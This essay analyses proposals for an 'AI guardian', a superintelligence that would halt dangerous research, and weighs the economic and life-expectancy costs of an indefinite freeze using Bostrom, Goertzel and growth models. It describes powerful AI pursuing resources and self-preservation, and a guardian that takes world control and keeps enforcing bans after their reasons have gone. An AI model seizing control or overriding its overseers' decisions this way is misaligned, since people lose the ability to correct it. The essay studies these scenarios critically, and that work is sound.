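# The costs of an AI guardian that halts dangerous research indefinitely

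## What is an AI guardian, and why would it stop research?

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI powerful enough to prevent anyone from developing technologies that it classes as catastrophic, such as engineered plagues or rival AI systems as strong as itself. Several writers have proposed versions of it, mostly because humanity may soon learn to build things that it cannot yet handle safely. The guardian would hold back that research until humanity can handle the results safely.

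The worry is that some of the research a guardian forbids might have cured diseases, lengthened lives or made people richer. Whoever wrote its rules may have been wrong about what to forbid, and a machine strong enough to enforce a ban against every government could also keep enforcing it after the reasons for it have gone.

Guardians exist chiefly to block superintelligence, which the physicist Max Tegmark defines in *Life 3.0* as general intelligence far beyond the human level. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good explained why it might arrive suddenly, in a passage reproduced in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would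 leave human minds far behind. Many writers call the upheaval that would follow the Singularity.

Such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain that extra resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. A powerful system that was indifferent to people could therefore take what they need to live. The result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. A world in which everybody survives but nothing important ever improves again might also meet that definition.

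A freeze is the guardian's ban on a class of research, and its downsides depend heavily on how long it lasts. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* lists three possibilities: a delay for a predetermined time, a delay until predetermined conditions hold, and a permanent delay. A freeze is temporary if it has an end date or a condition for ending, and indefinite if it has neither, even if nobody intends it to last forever. A freeze "until humanity is ready" is effectively indefinite unless there is a rule for recognising readiness.

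### Why anyone would want one

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits this to luck rather than wise policy.

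Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody knew then that a bomb would take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom considers what a government could do if a bomb had instead taken a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. It could ban nuclear physics, but physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but only after some cities had been destroyed, and many people would have hidden a supply. Even his optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, informant networks and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials.

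The hypothesis itself runs as follows. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their territory closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
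- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He chose a threshold well short of extinction because he thinks harm on this scale would already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

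Easily made weapons are only one possible cause of catastrophe. A new military technology might give a decisive advantage to whichever power struck first, so that ordinary fear would push states into war. An activity might benefit each of millions of people a little but do ruinous damage in total, as a much more severe version of global warming would. An experiment might also prove disastrous even though everyone had good reason to think it safe.

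Bostrom considers four responses to a world like this. The first, restricting technology, bears most directly on a freeze. Although he made the best-known argument for controlling dangerous inventions, he rejects a general halt to technological development. A halt would require inventive activity to stop almost entirely, everywhere, and the loss would be great enough to count as an existential catastrophe in its own right, which he calls permanent stagnation. He instead supports slowing the most dangerous lines of work (he names laser isotope separation, which could make uranium cheaper to enrich) and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

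Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much with easy weapons. Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it would take to bring down civilisation with some future technology, and that threshold could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it averts disaster only if the threshold falls within that small range. Bostrom suggests this would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, which is about what you get if the threshold could lie anywhere across six or three orders of magnitude, respectively.

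That leaves preventive policing within states and effective governance between them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If so, a world of eight billion contains over eight thousand such people, and threats of punishment will not deter them. Police would have to catch them during their preparations. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Algorithms interpret the feed in real time and pass it to human officers when something looks suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. But even perfect domestic policing would not stop a state that has reason to strike first, so he also wants governance between states.

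Bostrom is not recommending these measures. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he deliberately leaves aside almost all the dangers of surveillance and world government. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* corrects readers who miss this by quoting his qualification that the case for such measures is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Another forum reader, in the discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, proposes changing the urn metaphor so that some white balls lighten the ones still inside, meaning that some discoveries make later ones less dangerous. A century of medicine, for instance, has lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic. This seems right, and it counts against any broad freeze, because a guardian that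 halted research would also block discoveries that reduce future risks.

Fast AI progress makes the problem more urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, starts from the claim that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That progress might bring new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and other problems in quick succession. Human institutions would have to close both of Bostrom's gaps in those few years. Under the guardian proposals, an AI would close them instead.

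### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketched the most detailed of the early designs. Goertzel is an AI researcher who wants the Singularity and said that he wanted it "yesterday", so he came to the idea with some reluctance. His Nanny would be mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots, along with the world's robot factories, building automation and self-driving cars. Its designers would write an explicit set of goals into it, and it would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve them. The goals come to seven:

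1. It has a strong inhibition against changing its own goals.
2. It has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
3. It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within a set term, which Goertzel puts at 200 years.
4. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and practical scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers.
5. It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
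6. It has a strong inhibition against acts whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand.
7. It must stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals.

The fifth goal is the freeze, which applies to technologies that threaten the Nanny's work. These are somewhat different from technologies that threaten people. But under the fourth goal, the Nanny is supposed to keep curing people throughout the freeze, so Goertzel never imagined medicine standing still for two centuries. Anyone who blames his proposal for all the deaths from disease during a freeze has to explain why the fourth goal would fail.

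His argument for building the thing rests on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even for those who want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
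5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel's first premise means that people cannot halt technologies unaided, which is consistent with his argument for a machine that would. He argues that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than follow its example. The futurist Ray Kurzweil favours giving up only particular dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel thinks that even this would need something like a Nanny to enforce it.

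The first four premises are claims of fact, which Goertzel calls likely but uncertain. The fifth is a value judgement, and it makes his guardian a nanny, someone who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. Without it, the other four premises support a permanent guardian just as well. Goertzel described both kinds a year later in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). He discussed the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity comes in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humanity, or human-level AI, has given up trying. Goertzel argued that an AI Nanny is one way that could happen. Its builders, he wrote, might design it to delay the Singularity until people understood it better or to prevent it "eternally", and the same machinery would serve either purpose.

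### The night watchman and the gatekeeper

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) later proposed a guardian with a narrower role. The paper borrows from political theory the idea of a night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. Such a state only protects people from violence and theft and preserves its monopoly on force. The night-watchman ASI would do the same among nations. It would stop countries from invading one another, stop large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anything that would take away its power to do so, including the construction of comparably strong AI systems not aligned with it. Police would still handle ordinary murders. If Russia massed troops on the Polish border, the ASI would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the ASI would destroy the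 weapons without hurting the soldiers.

The author, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend), imagines that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, that the last stretch will take a year or two, and that researchers have basically solved alignment. This last assumption is a very large one, but the author argues that the world would still be frightening if it held. If many people had powerful AI, some of them could commit bioterrorism. If only a few did, a government that was falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than accept defeat. The night watchman would be the central part of a treaty between the rivals. They would agree on its duties in advance, and the major powers could later amend those duties or retire it by consensus. As it improved itself, it would raise the limit on how capable other AI could become.

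Readers of the post doubted that the watchman's remit would stay small. The author wants it to keep the peace, but also to block early claims to other parts of the galaxy, "underhanded" negotiating tactics such as extortion, and AI-enforced authoritarianism. One reader replied that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, and that no major nation would readily give up invasion as a last resort. The objection is strong because each extra duty, though sensible, requires the watchman to make more political judgements, which the comparison with Nozick's state was supposed to avoid.

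Tegmark's gatekeeper has the smallest remit. It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as necessary. This is one of twelve futures in Tegmark's book, which Ariel Conn (2017) summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology. People in this future live among helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence, and some have merged with machines. Conn writes that technological progress is "forever stymied".

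The gatekeeper is the least meddlesome guardian, yet it produces the longest freeze because nothing in its design ends the ban. It has no instruction to cure anyone, no date for handing over power and no procedure for retirement. Tegmark's list also includes a future named "1984", in which a human-run surveillance state permanently prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research, so a permanent freeze does not require a superhuman guardian. A machine might enforce the ban more reliably, which has drawbacks as well as benefits when the ban is permanent.

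### Is a guardian easier to build than a friendly superintelligence?

Much of Goertzel's case depends on his fourth premise. If building a safe Nanny is as hard as building a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest (a "Friendly AI"), then building the Nanny first gains no time, because anyone who could build it safely could build a Friendly AI instead. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised this objection in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. According to the summary in *Nanny AI*, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a Friendly AI.

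Goertzel had already answered a more extreme version of this objection in his 2011 essay, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed friendly. He found this "wholly implausible". A self-improving AI has to keep its goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself, which raises philosophical and technical problems that may have no solution, and its makers cannot foresee what an AI so much cleverer than they are will do. The Nanny would be designed not to rewrite itself much, so he thought building it was "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project that a determined effort could finish in a couple of decades.

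Goertzel is probably right that keeping the machine's intelligence nearly fixed removes one hard problem. But Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument only requires that most of the work remain, and the Nanny's goals give that claim some support. The sixth goal requires it to predict what a strong majority of humanity would oppose, and the fourth requires it to know what counts as an involuntary death. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to state human values formally, and that a machine ordered to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains until they wanted something easier. A Nanny that controls the world's robots could make this kind of mistake on a large scale without improving itself. Goertzel admits that specifying the goals is a tough problem with no perfect solution, and his only answer to what happens if somebody finds a fatal flaw just after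 the launch is "Oops." He relies on the seventh goal, openness to correction, but concedes that the Nanny might misread that one as well.

Goertzel expected the first advanced AI systems to have explicit goals that a designer could write in, like the architectures he was working on. He acknowledged that turning an AI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if its makers only weakly understood how it worked. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI* argues that every known intelligence is of this poorly understood kind, with billions of weights and only some probability of doing what anyone wants. Today's leading AI systems fit that description much better than they fit Goertzel's, which considerably weakens his fourth premise.

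The night-watchman proposal avoids the dispute by assuming that alignment is solved, but that assumption raises a related objection. Another reader asks why people who can build a superintelligence they trust wouldn't build one that makes humanity flourish. The post's implicit reply is that rival powers disagree about what flourishing is and would sooner accept a machine that only keeps the peace. Goertzel wants a guardian to give researchers time to solve a technical problem, whereas the night watchman would give people time to settle a political one. Progress on the technical problem would not necessarily help solve the political problem.

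*Narrow AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still a superintelligence and not easy to control. It proposes instead an "AI Police", a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, meaning software that handles particular tasks and has no general intelligence. This largely avoids the hard problem of alignment, but the result is much closer to Tegmark's "1984", with the people who run the police deciding what research to forbid and when, if ever, to allow it again.

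## How far would a ban on dangerous research spread?

The guardian proposals would forbid only a few technologies and allow all other research. But the list of forbidden technologies could grow until the ban caused the permanent stagnation that Bostrom warns of.

### How a narrow ban widens

The ban could spread far partly because of how the mandate is worded. Goertzel's fifth goal bans whatever threatens the Nanny's work, and almost any powerful invention could do that. A new kind of encryption could hide laboratories from the Nanny's surveillance, and a cheap portable power source would let people run computers where it could not find them. A guardian that took its instructions literally would have grounds to stop both, even though neither is a weapon.

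Enforcing a ban on AI research can also mean restricting things far removed from AI. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) lists scarce "commodities" that a global authority could restrict to enforce an AI ban, including supercomputers, programmers, knowledge of how to create AI, chip factories, internet access and electricity. Chip factories are the scarcest of these, with about 200 in the world when the paper was written. Closing them would cut off new computers for hospitals as well as for AI laboratories, and it might still fail, because people may already own enough graphics cards to build advanced AI. Turchin and colleagues accept that restrictions like these would have "significant economic consequences". But the authority they describe lacks a guardian's powers of inspection, and a guardian that could see what every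 chip was computing might leave the factories open.

Inspection helps much less with dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and bad ends. To design a vaccine, biologists study how a virus enters human cells and which mutations let it escape antibodies. The same findings would help someone who wanted the virus to spread. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, but a bank would want the same skill to find and fix its own weaknesses. A guardian could allow the knowledge and police its use, but nobody can withdraw a finding once it is public, so a cautious guardian would step in earlier, during basic research. Even Kurzweil, who thought that people could give up dangerous research selectively, conceded in a passage quoted by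 Goertzel that the hardest issue was "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable".

The ban may also have to widen because the guardian's abilities stay roughly fixed. Goertzel admits that the Nanny's inhibition against rapid self-improvement will stop it from becoming dramatically smarter, but he considers this drawback temporary. When critics asked how the Nanny would notice someone building a mind smarter than its own, he told them to picture an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

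That comparison is reasonable at first, but people, unlike chimps, would keep improving their tools. With better design software and narrow AI, human teams could eventually produce work the Nanny could not understand. It would then have to either approve projects it could not check or forbid them, and its mandate favours forbidding them. It would also target the tools, because they shrink its lead. Goertzel would inhibit only rapid change in the Nanny, so it could perhaps improve slowly and let research advance at the same pace. The night-watchman ASI largely avoids this problem because it improves itself and raises the limit on other AI as it does so, but its makers would have to trust a mind that keeps changing.

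Finally, the guardian's mistakes are much easier to see when it permits research than when it blocks it. Everyone would know about a permitted experiment that killed a million people, but if the guardian blocked an experiment that would have saved a million, they would die of familiar diseases and nobody could name the missing drug. Anyone reviewing the guardian's record would therefore find far more reasons to tighten the rules than to loosen them. Goertzel's sixth goal, the inhibition against acts that most people would oppose, does not help much here, because nobody can tell whether most people would have opposed forbidding a project without knowing what it would have found.

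Some designs give the guardian a reason to limit its bans, which a guardian that only had to prevent disasters would lack. The Nanny has a duty to help abolish disease, so it has a reason to consider the cures it is blocking. Tegmark's gatekeeper has instructions to interfere as little as necessary.

### One field or the whole economy?

A halt in one field need not slow the economy much. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and productivity in the industry has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year since 1987. If it had not grown at all, annual GDP growth would have been about 0.04 percentage points lower, counting only the direct effect. They also calculate that making every task now done by software infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. These effects are small because most production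 has what economists call weak links: it needs many different tasks, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Over a long period, though, a narrow ban becomes more expensive, because a field that stops improving while others advance can become the weak link that holds back growth. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines can never take over the last 3 per cent of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5 per cent a year. When they fit the model to US private business as a whole, this economy is indistinguishable for the first 75 years from one without the limit. A guardian would limit what research is allowed rather than what machines can do, but a frozen field that was essential would hold back the others in much the same way. The early generations under a 200-year freeze might therefore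 wrongly conclude that it cost almost nothing.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate the cost of a much broader halt, in which machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over any new tasks. US private business would then have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year it achieved. This estimate fits a ban that spread everywhere better than a ban on one technology.

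The 87 per cent figure is uncertain. The paper is a preliminary draft and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step it calls "heroic". If tasks are harder to substitute for one another than the paper assumes, the loss falls to 57 per cent. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper reports no figure for lost growth in that case.

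### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Even without a ban, growth may slow because new ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also finds that, in the United States as a whole, the growth produced by a given amount of research effort halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its effort in that time to keep growth constant.

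In semi-endogenous growth theory, economic growth comes from people finding new ideas. Because ideas get harder to find, growth can continue at a steady rate only if the number of people looking for them keeps rising. Moving more of the workforce into research would make a country richer without permanently raising its growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a recent version of the theory, in which population growth drives long-run economic growth, while saving and research intensity mainly affect the level of income.

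Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives a simple version of the model. If research effort stays constant, it reduces to

a' = g0·a^(1−β)

The terms are as follows:

- a is productivity relative to today, so it starts at 1.
- a' is the amount by which a rises per year.
- g0 is today's growth rate.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero they do not get harder, and growth continues at its present rate.

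Dividing both sides by a shows that the growth rate is g0·a^(−β). If β is 3, each doubling of productivity cuts the growth rate to an eighth of what it was. To solve the equation, multiply both sides by βa^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate at which a^β changes and the right side becomes the constant βg0. So a^β starts at 1 and rises by βg0 every year, which gives

a(t) = (1 + βg0t)^(1/β)

Suppose that g0 is 1 per cent a year, β is 3 and research effort stays constant for 200 years, the full term of Goertzel's Nanny. The bracket comes to 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 200 = 7, and its cube root is about 1.9, so productivity ends up at about 1.9 times today's level. Steady growth of 1 per cent would have raised it to about 7.4 times. By year 200 growth has slowed to 0.14 per cent a year, and because it keeps slowing, productivity would take more than 13,000 years to reach 7.4 times today's level.

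This is an illustration and not a forecast, and it depends heavily on β. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| β | Where the value comes from | Productivity after 200 years | Growth rate in year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas do not get harder to find | 7.4 times today's | 1% |
| 0.2 | Semiconductors alone (Bloom and colleagues) | 5.4 times | 0.71% |
| 2 | Whole economy, if researchers partly duplicate one another's work (Jones) | 2.2 times | 0.20% |
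| 3 | Whole economy, if they do not (Jones) | 1.9 times | 0.14% |

A value of 3 fits the literature on the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues divide the annual fall in US research productivity (about 5 per cent) by annual productivity growth (about 1.5 per cent) and get slightly more than 3. Jones and Tonetti use the equivalent of 3 in their simulations. The lower estimate of 2 changes the answer only a little.

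It is less certain whether ideas themselves are running out. Bloom and colleagues allow that companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position, or that cuts to basic research may have contributed to the decline. In either case, better policy might recover some growth even under a freeze. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark for calling ideas "harder" to find. That is a fair question about the word, but it makes little difference here because both the absolute and percentage gains shrink each year whenever β is above 1.

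The assumption of constant research effort may even be optimistic. Women in rich countries already have too few children on average to keep the population steady. Jones finds that if the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, income per person would level off at 60 to 90 per cent above today's. With a constant population, it would keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly.

The 1.9 describes any world in which research effort stops growing, with or without a freeze, so the gap between 1.9 and 7.4 can't all be assumed to be due to a guardian. Sustaining 1 per cent growth for two centuries with β at 3 would take 3 per cent more research effort every year, or about 400 times today's effort by the end. The human population will not grow 400-fold. A freeze is responsible only for the loss of whatever part of that extra effort AI would have supplied.

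### What AI researchers could add

An AI system that can do research can be copied, so the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that AI could sustain growth even without entirely replacing human researchers. They treat research as a set of tasks, all of them necessary. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and exponential growth continues without an increase in population.

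This depends on automation continuing. A single burst of automation would raise productivity but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. A guardian that let AI reach a high level and then froze it there would therefore leave people richer but bring back the old limit.

This is why a ban on AI research could do far more harm than the loss of the AI industry alone. It would take away a tool that researchers in every other field could use. Chips are another widely used tool. Semiconductors had the lowest β of all the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that research on chips has grown so fast because chips have so many uses. A guardian worried about AI would have a strong reason to restrict chips, so it might halt one of the fields where further research yields the most.

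AI might do more than sustain growth. In some models, fully automated research makes growth explode, with income becoming infinite in a finite time. Clancy stresses in *What if we could automate invention?* that this normally requires automating invention completely. In the simplest proof that Aghion and colleagues give, where people still make the goods, the result also requires β to be below 1, far lower than the estimates for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti get an explosion with β at 3, but only once machines do nearly every task in both making goods and finding ideas.

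Recent estimates of AI's economic effect differ enormously. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. A ban that kept the economy on the old trend would forgo that 13 per cent. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard these simulations as extremes and think the truth probably lies between them.

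Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the few slow human tasks that economists tend to think will hold back everything else. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years. How much a freeze would sacrifice depends heavily on who is right, and past data cannot settle that, because the dispute is about whether AI will eventually do the tasks that earlier machines could not.

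More AI in research might not always help, either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models companies that invent by combining existing ideas. In the model, AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, but the new opportunities also change how companies compete. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies combine ideas that are closer together, and further AI-enabled research slows the growth of knowledge. The result comes from a numerical simulation with chosen formulas, so it shows that the effect is possible but not where the turning point would be.

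All these figures come from models of the economy, not from counts of discoveries that AI has produced. They support the claim that a ban on AI research could cost much more than a ban on most other things, but not any particular estimate of that cost.

### Could the ban stay narrow?

Goertzel expected progress to continue under the Nanny. Borrowing a word from the futurist Max More, he said the Nanny would restrain the Singularity into a "Surge", a period of fast advances that stops short of the full upheaval. When asked about the possibility that researchers would solve the problem of safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, he replied that nobody would be dying in the meantime and people would be "having a pretty good time".

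Turchin and colleagues similarly distinguish a world with no advanced AI from one they call "Better now", in which civilisation stays much as it is but AI cures diseases, slows ageing and produces more goods. They expect the second world to involve some kind of AI Nanny.

Growth theory gives this view some support. Medicine and energy can progress without a superintelligence, and a guardian could ban research on building one while leaving those fields open. Narrow AI could help too. Jones and Tonetti cite AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein shapes, as an example of AI automating part of research. Aghion and colleagues' model requires only a steady supply of such systems, each taking over some of the remaining tasks. The guardian might also do research itself. If it were mildly superhuman and had robot factories and orders to abolish disease, it could supply much of the extra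 research effort that the human population cannot.

I think the case for a surge is therefore good for the first few decades of a freeze.

 

It is weaker for the later ones, because the tools that keep research moving also shrink the guardian's lead. A guardian whose abilities barely change would eventually have to restrict those tools or stop checking what people did with them. If it restricted them, automation would stop at its current level, and growth would again depend on the number of human researchers. A guardian that improved along with the tools could let the surge continue, but would bring back the risks of self-improvement that Goertzel designed the Nanny to avoid.

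## What would people living under the freeze lose?

Slower growth would leave people under a freeze poorer than they could have been, and they might also lose years of life, perhaps a great many. A superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and slow or stop ageing, but anyone who died while the guardian held it back would not benefit. A superintelligence that went wrong could kill people much sooner than disease or ageing would. How many years people lose to the freeze, if any, depends on how the risk of dying without these treatments compares with the risk of being killed by a superintelligence.

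Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses numbers to compare the risks of building superintelligence with the risks of delaying it. It responds to calls for a long or permanent halt, particularly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a global ban on advanced AI with no end date. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery that could kill them at once, when the risk of refusing it builds up day by day.

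He takes a person-affecting view and counts only the effects on people alive today. Extinction therefore counts as eight billion early deaths, with no added weight for the loss of later generations. This view suits the question of what people living under a freeze would lose, which is narrower than whether there should be a freeze.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options, launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. Without it, people live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

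Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The general condition is

x < 1 − q0m1/(q1m0)

The terms are as follows:

- m0 is the yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- m1 is the yearly risk of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1400.
- q0 is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
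- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

The formula works because someone who faces a constant yearly risk m of dying lives for 1/m years on average. Not launching is therefore worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x)q1/m1, so the condition holds when launching is worth more. The break-even risk would rise to 98.6 per cent if life after the launch were twice as good as life now, and fall to 33 per cent if the launch added only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality.

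"Never" in this model means a permanent freeze like the one Tegmark's gatekeeper would impose, with medicine stuck at its present level. The 97 per cent is the risk at which average lifespan stops rising, and it is so high because the life people could gain is 35 times as long as the one they would be risking. This is not the same as the risk that anyone ought to accept, since, as Bostrom points out, few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot.

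### How long is it worth waiting?

A choice between now and never is unfair to a temporary freeze, because researchers could use the time to make AI safer. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a proportional rate of λ a year. If people put off the launch by a short time dt, the delay has three effects on each person's expected years of life:

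- The person lives through the delay before facing the gamble, which adds dt.
- The risk at launch falls by λp·dt. Success is worth 1/m1 years, so this adds λp·dt/m1.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability m0·dt, and would lose a prospect worth (1 − p)/m1 years. This subtracts m0(1 − p)·dt/m1.

Waiting pays as long as the gains exceed the loss. Dividing by dt and multiplying by m1 gives m1 + λp > m0(1 − p), which rearranges to

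p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + λ)

The best time to launch is when p has fallen to the value on the right. With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1400 and λ at 0.1, that value is about 19 per cent, and a risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. These inputs are illustrative. The rule agrees with the one in an appendix to Bostrom's paper, which derives it by finding the launch date that maximises total expected life-years. His closest published figure, for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, is 9.4 years.

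Under this rule, the best delay is short when safety research is either very fast or very slow. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the best delay is about a year if the risk falls by 99 per cent a year, because the work is soon done. It is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay is zero, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. With no safety progress, launching immediately is best in the model even at a risk of 95 per cent.

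If a guardian's ban on dangerous AI research also stopped the research that makes AI safer, safety would barely improve during the freeze. People would go on dying and get almost nothing in return.

All of these waits are too short because the model gives everybody the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, whatever their age. The actual rate is less than 0.8 per cent (62 million deaths a year among eight billion people), because most people are still too young to be in much danger. The model's death rate is therefore about three times too high at the start of a delay. Using the actual rate would lengthen the wait in the example from 9.5 years to about 20. The answer lies somewhere between the two, because today's population would die faster as it aged. For very long freezes, the model understates deaths instead. A constant 2.5 per cent leaves 8 per cent of today's people alive after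 a century, but without better medicine the real figure would be close to zero.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then adds features of how people value their lives, one at a time. The table shows the best delay after each addition, using figures from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| What the model includes | 20% starting risk, falling 10% a year | 50% starting risk, falling 10% a year | 80% starting risk, falling 10% a year | 80% starting risk, falling 1% a year |
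|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
| Plus aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

The discount is for pure impatience, meaning that people care less about a year of life simply because it comes later. It lengthens the best wait when the launch mainly offers extra years in the distant future, because people would be risking their present lives to get them. But when life after the launch is also much better, impatient people want it to start sooner. With a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch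 is no better than before, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life is twice as good.

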